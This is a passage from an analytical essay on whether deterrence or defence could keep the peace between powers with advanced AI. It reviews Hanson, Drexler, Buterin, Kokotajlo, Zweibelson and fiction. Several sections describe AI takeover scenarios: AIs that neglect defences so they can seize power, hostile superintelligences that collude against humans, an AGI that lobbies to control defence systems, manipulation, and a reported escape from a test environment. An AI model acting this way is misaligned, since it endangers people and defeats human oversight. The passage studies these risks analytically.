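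### Fixed cities and spare copies

Em cities would be easy to find and hard to move. Hanson calculates that ems running at a thousand times human speed have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Cooling pipes would take up roughly half of a city's volume. The cities would probably be near the sea and towards the poles, where cooling is easier, according to Reason. A few nuclear warheads might destroy such a city, and damage to its cooling system might be enough to shut it down.

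A crowded city may invite a first strike if it keeps its weapons inside, because a single attack could destroy both its industry and its ability to retaliate. If the weapons are on hidden submarines, crowding favours restraint, because even a few surviving warheads could ruin the attacker.

Fast minds would make missile crises less dangerous by giving governments more time to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might take ten minutes to arrive, which is about a week for an em at a thousand times human speed. A government that can spend a week checking a warning has less need to launch at the first alarm. An attack through computer networks would leave much less time, and slower ems and humans might not notice it until it was over.

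Hanson says ems can afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of their own time, so a backup kept in another city could survive an attack that destroyed the em's own city. But the backup would need hardware to run on, and ems already earn little more than the rent for theirs. After a war that destroyed much of the world's hardware, many backups would stay in storage. This helps explain why ems who do not fear death might still fear war. A ruler with guaranteed hardware in another city would have less to fear and might take more risks.

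Stored copies are also a danger to their owners. Hanson expects ems to fear "mind theft", because a thief could torture or enslave a stolen copy. A conqueror who captured a city's archives could do this to its whole population. This risk gives a city good reason to avoid starting a war it might lose, but also a reason to keep fighting if it is losing.

Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. Ems trust their clan more than we trust our families. If the same clans lived in every city, each would suffer losses on both sides of a war, which might restrain them from fighting. The British, German and Russian monarchs of 1914 were cousins and their countries still went to war, but a clan would have far more members at risk.

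Copies could also help with Fearon's problem of private information. Hanson describes a "safe" into which two ems each send a temporary copy. One copy tells the other its secret, and the safe lets out only a single yes or no before both copies end. The em who doesn't know the secret then learns whether it would agree if it knew. Hanson suggests that rulers could use safes to reassure their citizens, but rival cities might use them too. With a safe, Japan could have shown its war plan in 1904 to a copy of a Russian leader, who could have reported only whether Russia should take the threat seriously. The copy would still have needed some way to check that the plan and the forces were real, and a safe would not help with the commitment problem.

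### Who decides, and who has no deterrent

Hanson argues that strong central rulers are easier to sustain among ems because a ruler can run faster than everyone else and put copies of itself in the posts that require the most trust. Cities might also commit themselves to "decision markets", in which speculators bet on what would follow from each possible policy and the government adopts the one with the best forecast. A city that used these markets to maximize its long-term influence would go to war if speculators expected war to increase that influence, but its rivals would see the attack coming if the prices were public.

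Ems might vote in proportion to their speed, which Hanson considers workable. This would give most votes to fast ems, who have the least reason to worry about a distant war. If a war that destroys everything had a 1% chance of happening each year, it would come after 100 calendar years on average. In that time, an em at a thousand times human speed would live 100,000 years, and a retired em at a thousandth of human speed would live about five weeks. Slate Star Codex has a joke about this, in which someone drops a nuclear bomb on the data centres shortly after an em retires.

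Humans have the weakest position because they can't earn wages and think too slowly to take part in em politics. Hanson hopes they might be treated like today's retirees, whom people rarely kill or rob. According to Slate Star Codex, he reasons that rich ems would not want to confiscate human property in case someone later confiscated theirs, and that slow em retirees would have similar interests to humans. This protection comes from law rather than deterrence, so it lasts only as long as the ems have reasons to keep the law.

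### Would competition prevent war?

Some reviewers discussed stability, though most focused on other topics. Reason's reviewer warns that the stability of em civilisation "is not guaranteed" and mentions possible conflicts between cities, between fast and slow ems, and between rich and poor clans. The reviewer also thinks temporary copies might resist being ended, but acknowledges that they would have little time or computing power to rebel.

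Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, commented on Alexander's Slate Star Codex review that he expected the ems to build superintelligent AI after about two years, during an arms race in which at least some competitors would have strange and unethical values. He called this scenario gloomy. Hanson considers it quite unlikely that an AI would improve suddenly in one small place and take over the world, so in his future no city gains a decisive strategic advantage that way. Alexander objected that such a leap is no stranger than civilisation passing from humans to ems within a year or two. If he is right, one city's discovery could end the balance of power between the cities.

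The economist Bryan Caplan estimated in Econlib (2016) that only about 2% of the book concerns biological humans. He also expected people to choose robot-like humans to emulate, which would make it harder to predict em wars from the behaviour of ordinary older people. Hanson replied that most of his predictions would hold even if Caplan's main criticisms were right, and challenged him to test this on five random pages. On one of the pages Caplan drew, quoted in *Hanson's Predictions* on his blog Bet On It, Hanson predicts that em competition would replace inefficient arrangements more aggressively than ours does.

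Hanson could defend the peace in a similar way. Cities that wasted resources on war would fall behind those that did not, and similar states have often competed for long periods without constant fighting. In Italy, for instance, the main powers kept a rough balance for 40 years after the Peace of Lodi in 1454. But Italian city-states had often fought one another before then, as had those of ancient Greece. Competition can also reward success in war, and The Age of Em itself says that farmers' advantages in war helped farming replace foraging. Slate Star Codex calls it dangerous for a forecaster to assume that competition will produce the best institutions. The assumption is especially doubtful here, since a war that is wasteful overall may still benefit the city that starts it.

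Hanson's treatment of war counts as argued, since he gives reasons why ems might fight more or less than people do. He gives a thinner account of what would deter them, relying mainly on their fear of destruction. His chapter summaries include figures for the speed of ems, the distance between them and the growth of their economy, but not for the outcome of a war, so war is not modelled. He does not stipulate peace either, since he expects big wars to become more common and accepts that instability could cut short the lives of slow retirees.

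## Drexler's AI services and Buterin's reply to AI 2027: peace through defence

Hanson's em cities would avoid war mainly because they feared its destruction. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler instead describes a world that is safe because attacks fail, so nobody has to threaten punishment. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also puts his hopes in defence in his reply to *AI 2027*. If Drexler and Buterin are right, rival powers could stop depending on deterrence, but they would first have to survive long enough to build their defences.

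### Many services instead of one mind

Drexler expects superintelligence to look more like today's AI industry, in which many systems each provide a service, than like the single agent with its own goals that many writers on AI risk picture. A translation system, for example, could know a lot about chemistry and psychology and use that knowledge only to translate. Some services would develop new services, until together they could do almost any task, including AI research. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. AI would still speed up its own progress, but through a research process that people could inspect, and no system would need to rewrite itself.

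CAIS could still be dangerous, because people could use the services to attack each other or to build hostile agents. Drexler is hopeful mainly because many people would have such services. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "superpower" as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined ability of everyone else, so only one agent can have a particular superpower at a time. Drexler distinguishes this from a "supercapability", which only has to be enormous by present standards. An AI that could break into any computer in 2019 would have a supercapability, but it would have no superpower in a world where equally good AI had already repaired the software.

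CAIS does not rule out a dominant country, and its safety depends on how people use the services. Drexler accepts that a group with private research tools could pull far ahead of its competitors and gain a decisive strategic advantage. CAIS is therefore compatible with the future Aschenbrenner expects, and rivals could have the same reasons for a preventive attack.

### A world that prepares in time

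Drexler argues that a well-prepared world need not fall to a hostile superintelligence. His argument has four steps.

1. Superintelligent services can arrive before superintelligent agents that pursue their own goals.
2. People can use these services to design and build defences.
3. If nobody opposes this work, the defenders can put enormous resources into it.
4. Defences on this scale can restrain superintelligent agents, including ones that do not share human values.

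The work would begin with a simulated contest in which some AI systems invented attacks and others designed defences. To leave a wide margin of safety, the simulations could give attackers better methods but defenders far more resources. People would then deploy the winning defences before any real threat appeared. They would also watch physical activity closely enough to know the most that any untrustworthy group could do, and intervene if the group became dangerous. Drexler mentions one small precedent, an operating system with mathematical proofs of its security.

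He wants the security services to be impartial but does not say who would run them. He expects "civilizations as a whole" to pursue such goals, but in most AI futures civilisation consists of rival governments. He openly sets aside the "thorny" questions of what people would perceive, want and be able to do. He therefore assumes peace between the great powers during the preparations, though he does argue that a prepared world could resist a hostile AI.

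Rivals might not see the services as defensive. Drexler describes the security dilemma, in which weapons a country builds for protection can also threaten others and so lead to an arms race. His own proposal could create such a dilemma. Surveillance good enough to limit what every suspect group could do might also find missile submarines, and China would hardly let America run such a system. Blagden (2021) writes in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that defensive realists think a government may be able to infer a rival's intentions from the forces the rival chooses, while offensive realists think this is hopeless because an aggressor has good reason to look peaceful.

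The third step also assumes that no government would launch a preventive attack. A government that expected a rival's defences to make its own weapons useless would have a reason to oppose the work, by force if necessary. Drexler sees this danger in a different plan, which is to use a single benevolent AI to take control of the world. He doubts that anyone could do this without provoking "effective, preemptive opposition from powerful actors". A country that built perfect defences for itself alone might provoke the same opposition.

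### How a shield can invite an attack

Strong defences on both sides can make deterrence unnecessary, but a defence that stops only retaliation can make a first strike attractive. Suppose countries A and B each have 100 missiles, 90 at known sites and 10 on hidden submarines. A fires all its missiles at B's known sites, and each one that gets through can destroy two of B's missiles. B then fires whatever it has left at A's cities.

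| Shields | B's missiles destroyed | B's missiles left | Missiles that reach A's cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has one | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Each side can stop 20 missiles | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Each side can stop 100 missiles | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A can stop 100, and B has no shield | 90 | 10 | 0 |

If neither country has a shield, A would lose ten cities to retaliation after striking first, so deterrence probably holds. If each has a shield that can stop 20 missiles, 80 still get through in a full attack, but the attacker's shield stops everything the victim has left. Whichever country strikes first then escapes retaliation, so each has reason to fear that the other will. If both shields can stop 100 missiles, neither country can hurt the other, even in retaliation. If only A has such a shield, A can attack B without fear of retaliation, so B's best time to attack is before A finishes building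 it.

The problem is therefore how to get from no shields to complete ones. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also finds that an intermediate position can be the worst. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. A strong defensive advantage is best for them because a few weapons are enough to deter attack. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and small. In between, the states need many weapons to deter each other, and any war is large.

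The effect on deterrence also depends on what a defence protects. Better defences around missile sites, or around the networks that carry orders to submarines, help a country to retaliate and so strengthen deterrence, but defences over cities weaken the other side's threat to retaliate. Air filters that protect people from a biological weapon do not stop a nuclear warhead, so they leave nuclear deterrence unchanged.

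### The late pivot

Drexler returned to the problem in a series of Substack essays. He grants that deterrence has kept the nuclear peace, but in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he calls it fragile because one failure could be catastrophic. He no longer assumes that everyone will cooperate from the start. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* he expects governments to keep competing for now and describes how they could change course late in the race.

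1. Analysts study how AI could help design defences and inspection systems. Experts from rival countries hold unofficial talks, which reveal some common ground. Official policy does not have to change yet.
2. Governments become so uncertain about where the race is leading that they reconsider it. Military establishments agree to help develop the new defences, and the analysts' contingency plans become the basis for negotiations.
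3. The powers change their forces quickly and in a coordinated way, while inspectors check each step. Success makes further cooperation easier.
4. The great powers remain independent and still have quarrels, but these no longer threaten anyone's existence.

AI would make the third stage possible by greatly speeding up the design and manufacture of complicated systems. Drexler thinks a credible timetable for changing military forces might be a few years, while a realistic one might be only months.

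Drexler's first answer to the preventive-attack problem is that no government can know how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals are developing or who would win a war in which both sides had adaptive AI. If neither government knows who will be ahead next year, neither has a clear reason to fight today. He accepts that this uncertainty would no longer prevent war if one country became confident of winning, because a rival might then see an existential threat and strike first. China is in a similar position in November 2027 in *AI 2027*. Uncertainty can also cause wars because, as Fearon explained, two governments may both overestimate their chances.

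Coordination is a stronger answer. If both countries build their shields at the same pace under inspection, neither becomes invulnerable while the other is still exposed. They could still pass through the dangerous stage at which each shield is just good enough to stop a retaliation weakened by a first strike. They could reduce this risk by protecting their missiles before their cities, so that a first strike would destroy few missiles and the victim could still retaliate. Drexler does not specify an order, although it could determine whether the transition is safe.

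Drexler also expects AI to create so much wealth that fighting over shares of it would be foolish. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he assumes that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, so that each tenfold increase is worth the same. Suppose a country has 1 unit of wealth today. It could peacefully get 1,000 units, or gamble on getting 1,800 and stay at 1 if it lost. On this scale the outcomes are worth 3, about 3.26 and 0, so it should gamble only if its chance of winning is above 92%. If it valued every unit equally, a 56% chance would be enough.

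This is a good reason for a leading country not to grab everything. It is less reassuring to a government that fears losing power, as the Chinese government does in *AI 2027*, because that government could fall no matter how rich China became. Drexler agrees that abundance does not provide security, and that lasting peace also requires working defences and proof that nobody is about to strike. He suggests "structured transparency", in which inspectors learn particular facts without seeing everything. For instance, automated systems could remove secrets from documents or answer only questions that both countries had approved.

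Drexler's late pivot counts as argued. He explains why governments might want it and how AI could make it fast, but he gives no capabilities or payoffs that would show whether a country falling behind would wait for it. He also thinks a continued military build-up could usefully press adversaries to recognise their real interest in cooperation. But if the build-up went too well, it would give those adversaries the motive for preventive attack that the pivot is supposed to remove.

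### Buterin: where did everyone else's defences go?

Buterin published his reply to *AI 2027* on his own website in July 2025. He mainly objects that in the race ending, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. In the same scenario, cures for cancer and ageing arrive by 2029. Buterin finds it hard to believe that people with this technology would still be helpless against a virus in 2030.

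Buterin starts with the biological weapons that kill humanity in *AI 2027*. Cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick tests that prompt people to isolate by another 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others in an unprotected population. Dividing 15 by 18 gives about 0.83, so the outbreak would shrink. The calculation depends on detection, and the weapon in *AI 2027* spreads quietly. If tests missed it, the combined factor would be only 6 and each case would lead to 2.5 more. Buterin's remedy is to monitor the environment constantly for genetic sequences that nobody has seen before.

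Other sources are less hopeful about biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biological attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. It also warns that AI developed for defence can help attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a poison designed by a somewhat weaker one. Filters and ultraviolet lamps partly avoid this difficulty because they work against many germs without a new cure for each.

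Buterin expects defenders to beat hackers in the end. At first, an attacker with a superintelligent bug-finder would discover many flaws. But if everyone had such tools, developers could find the flaws before releasing their software. He cites a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, though the figures come from an AI-generated survey and are weak evidence. His more persuasive argument starts from *AI 2027* itself, which describes a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times faster than people. If they could not write secure code for a critical system, Buterin says, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario depicts.

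A superintelligence might instead persuade people that they need no defences. Buterin would give people their own AI systems, which would run locally, be loyal to their users and warn them about manipulation. These systems could help even if they were slightly less capable than the superintelligence. Getting them to everybody by 2027 would be difficult, but he thinks protecting the politicians, officials and programmers who make important decisions might be enough. He also wants people to get their information from many separate sources, so that no single AI controls what everyone hears.

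Buterin's biological defences do not cover mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). He argues that these could not produce the sudden, clean victory in AI 2027 and that people could more easily see how to defend against them. His proposals also require that the leading AI does not control every local security force, cannot immediately hack them all, and does not control what everyone believes.

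Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an already powerful AI from starting a biological war, though he does not claim that people would win such a war against a superintelligence. Suppose that killing everyone would raise the value of the AI's future from 95 to 100, while a failed attack would reduce it to 0. The AI should then attack only if its chance of success is above 95%. Defences that would work only some of the time could therefore prevent the attack, provided that the AI is content to wait and does not expect people to become more dangerous.

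Buterin argues that slower actors can be safe without catching up with the leader. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. But slower actors must not fall so far behind that they have no comparable technology. He therefore wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, and thinks an American race to beat China could make everyone less safe. He still favours slowing down superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, because this would give defenders more time.

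Buterin writes mainly about defence against an AI, but his argument also applies to China's choice in *AI 2027*. If a country with the second-best AI could protect itself, China would have less to fear from an American lead and less reason to attack. America would also gain less from winning the race.

### Kokotajlo's answer

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) reposts Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong and comments on it passage by passage. He agrees that a friendly superintelligence at a rival company could prepare defences against any particular weapon, but he thinks power would already be too concentrated for this to happen. He imagines that in 2028 the leading AI companies absorb, join with or crush their competitors. In this scenario, the AI systems that produce the cures for cancer and ageing also intend to take over, and they can neglect whichever defences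 would stop them.

This is a reasonable explanation of why defences do not improve, but *AI 2027* does not spell it out. Kokotajlo calls it his "headcanon", his private understanding of the story. The explanation also depends on nobody noticing that defence is being neglected. Tom Davidson, another commenter, suggested asking human experts for their 50 best ideas for defensive technology and comparing them with the AI's list. If the AI had left out an excellent idea, its makers would have reason to be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that people would probably disagree about what the omission meant and so fail to act.

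Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how large a lead is too large. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, though at least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI. Davidson answered that new factories and equipment take years to spread, so a six-month delay might not matter. As with Aschenbrenner's claim about leads of a few months, much depends on whether the defences are software or physical equipment that has to be built.

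Kokotajlo also objects that even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat the enormous robot forces of Consensus-1 to avoid losing the war. He is right about defence, but France also has missile submarines, which could deter an attack. It would need only to keep them hidden, keep their orders secure, and threaten enough factories and data centres to make conquest not worthwhile. Good computer security would help it to do so. Even in *AI 2027*, nuclear weapons make Agent-5 cautious.

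The number of AIs may matter less than whether any of them will side with people. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, warned that several hostile superintelligences might cooperate against humanity and divide what they won, as Agent-4 and Deep-2 plan to do in Veld's scenario. Davidson thought one of them might betray the others in return for a reward from humans. Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer enough or be able to tell which AI was telling the truth.

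Kokotajlo conceded that hostility to open-source AI carries risks and that building a single AI hegemon is not the only way forward. He also said a real takeover might look more like a messy war than the clean attack in AI 2027, which he and his co-authors had kept simple partly to save space. He disagreed with Buterin that making everyone harder to hurt is better than hunting down attackers, arguing that societies catch murderers instead of giving everybody body armour. He then challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario of about five pages, running to 2035. This would be a useful test because Buterin would have to say who builds each defence, when they finish it, and why the leading AI lets them.

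### Does more investment favour defence?

Buterin and Drexler both expect that defenders will eventually defeat attackers if enough work goes into defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine a version of this idea in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They find that when both sides invest more, the extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later in several kinds of conflict.

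Their simplest example concerns "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw, the two sides search independently, and nobody adds new flaws during the search. If the attacker spends effort A and the defender D, neither more than N, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

A × (N − D) / N

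If there are ten flaws and each side puts in two units of effort, the attacker finds two flaws and the defender misses 80% of them, so the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. With five units each, the attacker has 2.5. With ten units each, the defender finds every flaw and the attacker has none to use. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Land war can follow the same pattern. France did not extend its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went around it in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the defence might have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

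*AI 2027* cites this paper when it describes a "cyberwarfare deadlock". The paper supports the prediction that AI will eventually favour cyberdefence, but only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than programmers add new ones. It doesn't establish that America and China would be deadlocked in 2027, when OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power. The examples above give both sides equal effort. Suppose instead that America always puts in five times as much effort as China, and that each splits its effort equally between attack and defence. Each country's systems have ten flaws, and effort beyond ten units finds nothing more.

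| American effort | Chinese effort | Flaws America can use against China | Flaws China can use against America |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, more effort first gives the stronger country a one-sided advantage, and leads to deadlock only when China can find all its own flaws. The middle row fits the story better than the word "deadlock" does, because sabotage in the story hurts China more than America. In that row, China is still losing even though its defences are improving.

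Real defenders may never reach the last row. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result depends on companies investing in defence, and that an attacker who invests will have the advantage over a company that does not. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) suggests that new AI may help attackers more, partly because the most capable systems are becoming expensive to run. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* still expects defenders to benefit in the long term, even though an OpenAI model escaped a supposedly secure test environment in July 2026 and hacked an outside company. That advantage may come too late for a government that has to decide this year whether to attack.

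Garfinkel and Dafoe do not claim that stronger defence would bring peace. They set aside the advantage of striking first, and they note that scholars disagree about whether an offensive advantage makes war more likely. They find that missile defence probably does not follow the same pattern as hacking. If an attacker fires 10 missiles, the defender fires 10 interceptors, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its target, five missiles get through on average. If each side fires 100, 50 get through. The defender could change this only by filling the air with so many interceptors that no missile could pass, which seems implausible because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

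Drexler has a possible answer to this in a footnote to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*. He writes that comparisons of attack and defence usually assume both sides deploy similar numbers of weapons, but AI could make defences vastly more numerous. In the same missile model, ten interceptors for each of 100 missiles would let through an average of about 0.1 missiles (100 × 0.5¹⁰). If the rival then built 900 more missiles, they would again equal the defender's 1,000 interceptors, and 500 would get through. Drexler's peace therefore needs a reliable limit on offensive weapons as well as enormous defences, and the powers would have to agree on that limit while each could still destroy the other.

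## Prize-contest worlds and fiction with several AI powers

Drexler at first assumed that the great powers would stay at peace while they prepared their defences. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, ran a contest in 2022 that required entries to describe a world at peace. It offered up to $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of a good future in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI at least as good as a human at every task. Teams from 44 countries entered, 144 in all.

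### A contest that ruled out war

The rules of the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* required a "steady, if uneasy, power equilibrium" between the United States, the European Union and China, with no major wars or other global catastrophes. Entrants therefore could not submit a world in which deterrence had failed badly.

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave the reasons in the institute's podcast interview *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). The organisers wanted AI to be the one great change, so they kept the rest of the world roughly as it was. This excluded both a world government and a world of countless small powers. They also wanted hopeful futures, because writers already produce plenty of dystopias.

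Aguirre admitted some tension between the enormous power of AGI and a world map that looked much like today's. He left entrants to explain how people had kept control of AGI and which institutions had made this possible. They had to work backwards from a fixed outcome, which can be useful but can't show that the outcome is likely.

"Peace Through Prophecy", which shared second place, relies on better ways of making decisions, including prediction markets. Its creators discuss new forms of government in a 2023 episode of *Imagine a World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast series about the contest. They also discuss whether today's governments would act only after a shock such as an AI-driven war. A scare can help, as when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals the year after the Cuban missile crisis. But the shock would have to frighten governments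 without becoming a major war, and nobody can arrange that in advance.

Prediction markets could reduce one of Fearon's causes of war. If American and Chinese leaders both trusted a market's estimate of who would win, they would be less likely to both expect victory. However, the officials who know most about secret weapons could not bet on that knowledge without revealing some of it. Good forecasts could also make the commitment problem worse. Drexler hoped that uncertainty about the future would discourage preventive attacks, and a market that correctly predicted two years ahead that China would be helpless would remove that uncertainty.

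The other second prize went to a joint team from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and another Cambridge research centre (CSER, *FLI Worldbuilding Contest*, 2022). In their world, "Core Central", global challenges have led to more centralisation, and one advanced AI system serves everyone. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode about it, *Imagine*, raises the question of whether such a system would lead to a world "beyond" nation states.

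A shared AI could keep the peace much as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*, but in both cases governments might fight before the AI was running. Shared dangers give governments a reason to cooperate, but many competed for masks and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. The idea also fits the contest's rules awkwardly, since three powers that leave their most important decisions to one machine are no longer really balancing each other.

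A third-place entry, "Hall of Mirrors", shows how much the absence of major war depended on the contest rules. The Future of Life Institute describes it as a deeply unstable world where nothing is as it seems and today's structures of power have eroded. Fearon would expect governments in such a world to misjudge each other often, but the rules did not allow any of their mistakes to lead to a major war.

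### Twelve hours from takeover to war

*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by the military theorist Ben Zweibelson published by Marine Corps University Press, argues that conventional strategy cannot contain or manage AGI. It opens with a short story that depicts a war to support this argument.

OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026. China follows in 2027, helped by stolen research, and the American government takes over the American systems. Western policy forbids any AGI from harming humans. Over the next three years of great prosperity and military preparation, American AGI designs defences that make any incoming missile useless. It then begs for control of every American defence system, insisting that nothing else can stop the Chinese AGI from destroying the free world, and takes control on 27 May 2030.

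Within 12 hours the Chinese AGI estimates the threat at nearly 100% and launches a worldwide attack. The two systems destroy each other in a fight that people cannot see, and neither side is sure who won. The fight also destroys almost all modern technology, which sets humanity back to the seventeenth century.

The Chinese attack is preemptive. Suppose peace is worth 1 to the Chinese AGI and destruction 0, and that it will not survive if the American AGI strikes first. If it puts the chance of an American strike at 98%, waiting is worth 0.02, so it should attack even with a 3% chance of surviving the war. If it put the chance at 40%, waiting would be worth 0.6, and it should attack only if its chance of survival was above 60%. The decision depends almost entirely on the estimated chance of an American strike, and the story doesn't explain how the Chinese AGI arrives at it.

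Zweibelson offers a reason later in the article. He borrows Bostrom's term "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and expects a superintelligence to tolerate no competitor. If an AGI in Berkeley noticed that another was about to emerge in Beijing, he writes, it would move to eliminate its rival "at all costs". If every AGI behaves like this, the Chinese estimate is correct. But an AGI with goals has to weigh the risk to itself, because eliminating a rival is little use if it perishes as well. The AIs in Veld's sequel to *AI 2027* want power as much as Zweibelson's do, but they settle for a share of the universe.

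The story has other gaps. Each AGI can evidently retaliate, since each destroys the other, so the threat of retaliation should have deterred the Chinese AGI from starting the war. China's best time to attack was before the Americans finished their missile shield, but it waits until they have both the shield and an AGI commanding it. If the Chinese AGI thinks a thousand times faster than a person, 12 hours gives it the equivalent of about 16 months, but it never tries to question, threaten or bargain with its rival. Zweibelson could easily fill some of these gaps, for example by adding that China didn't know the shield worked.

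In the main text, Zweibelson makes a fuller case for a preventive attack. He argues that a country on the verge of AGI may be vulnerable only until it can use it, and that its rivals could never catch up afterwards. For some governments, AGI might therefore be the only emerging threat that could justify a nuclear first strike. He points out that Aschenbrenner's proposals omit this possibility. Like Aschenbrenner, he assumes that the winner could overcome any nuclear arsenal, but he doesn't analyze submarines, sensors and interceptors in detail as Pimpale does.

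He wants democracies to use sanctions, trade restrictions and export controls to stop China and Russia from reaching AGI before they do or soon after. If these measures succeed, they could provoke the kind of attack he warns about, which is the dilemma Katzke and Futerman described. He mentions that a hostile regime might launch a "spoiling attack", but he doesn't weigh that danger against the benefits of a longer lead.

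A second story, near the end of the article, describes a more limited attack. Russia has fallen far behind in AI and failed to steal it. In July 2030, Russia explodes four nuclear weapons in low orbit. It claims it acted moments before a mysterious cyberattack paralysed its missile defences. Within two days, every satellite in low and middle orbits is gone. Other countries agree on sanctions but not on a military response.

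This is a more believable failure of deterrence, because Russia does great damage without hitting a city, and its rivals have good reason not to start a nuclear war over satellites. The stability-instability paradox allows for attacks like this. But Zweibelson gives only Russia's account of the cyberattack, so readers can't tell whether Russia struck preemptively, made a mistake or used the cyberattack as an excuse to hold back its rivals.

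Deterrence fails in both stories, so the label is "denied". Zweibelson wants to illustrate what he calls phantasmal war, a conflict that people cannot perceive or understand. A crisis that ended with a phone call between the two AGIs would not have illustrated it.

### Whether to bomb Jupiter

In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), set in the twenty-fourth century, two sides have been in a stand-off for generations. Publishers Weekly describes one side as godlike and possibly insane former humans who uploaded themselves into computers and built a civilisation on Jupiter. The other is the Solar Union, a socialist society of thirty billion ordinary people. Its front-line force, the Cassini Division, destroys anything that rises out of Jupiter's atmosphere. Ellen May Ngwethu, one of the Division's leaders, wants to wipe out the post-humans.

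HILOBROW's *Diamond Age 75 (53)* (2020) calls the planned attack preemptive, although it would be preventive if Ellen mainly fears what the post-humans may become.

The case for the attack starts with what the post-humans have done. They took apart Jupiter's moon Ganymede, opened a wormhole and have bombarded the inner solar system with computer viruses for generations, according to SFWA's *The Cassini Division* (2015). Nobody knows what else they can do. Hachette's *The Cassini Division* adds that the viruses keep most of the solar system's resources out of human reach, so even the present stand-off harms humans.

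Ellen's philosophy, which her society calls "the true knowledge", gives her little reason to hold back. According to this philosophy, which Allbery (2023) quotes at length in *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod*, people are free to do whatever is in their power, and when interests conflict, each side should pit its strength against the other's. Ellen regards anyone but ordinary, non-uploaded humans as a threat to humanity's existence.

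A better argument for attacking does not need this philosophy. The post-humans evolve so fast that they have gone through untold generations since they settled on Jupiter. Even if the present generation sincerely promised peace, its descendants might have different aims and much greater power. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem that governments have when a change of leaders makes their promises harder to keep.

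Other members of the Division want to try talking first. Yee (2003), in *The Cassini Division*, reports that Ellen loses the debate over whether to bomb the post-humans or communicate with them. Yee also notes that the post-humans keep some continuity with their human past, so they may not be completely alien. Allbery adds that MacLeod's post-humans do not all want the same thing and go through sudden collapses. Some might become allies, and delay might not favor them, which weakens the case for attacking now.

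An attack on Jupiter might also fail to remove the danger, because more post-humans are in storage on New Mars, a capitalist colony at the far end of the wormhole, where someone could revive them. But talking is risky too, since the Division would have to accept signals from beings known for sending viruses.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely the post-humans are to be hostile and how much their lives matter. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of success and humanity dies if it fails. Suppose also that if humanity waits, hostile post-humans will destroy it and peaceful ones will leave it alone. If h is the chance that they are hostile, and survival is worth 1, attacking is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 1 − h. Someone who cares only about humans, as Ellen does, should attack if h is above 20%. Someone who thinks that killing a peaceful civilisation would be as bad as losing humanity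 should count a successful attack on peaceful post-humans as worth 0. Attacking is then worth 0.8h, which is more than 1 − h only if h is above about 56%.

As Allbery says, MacLeod gives readers reasons to think Ellen is right and reasons to think she is wrong. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, could not decide whether she was humanity's saviour, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both.

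The long stand-off is easier to explain than the peace in many AI forecasts, and it depends more on defence than on deterrence. The Division shoots down whatever leaves Jupiter, and it uses mechanical computers because the post-humans can infect any digital one. Allbery can think of no other science fiction novel in which unmodified humans fight a sudden leap in machine intelligence to a standstill. MacLeod uses the post-humans' collapses to help make the stand-off plausible.

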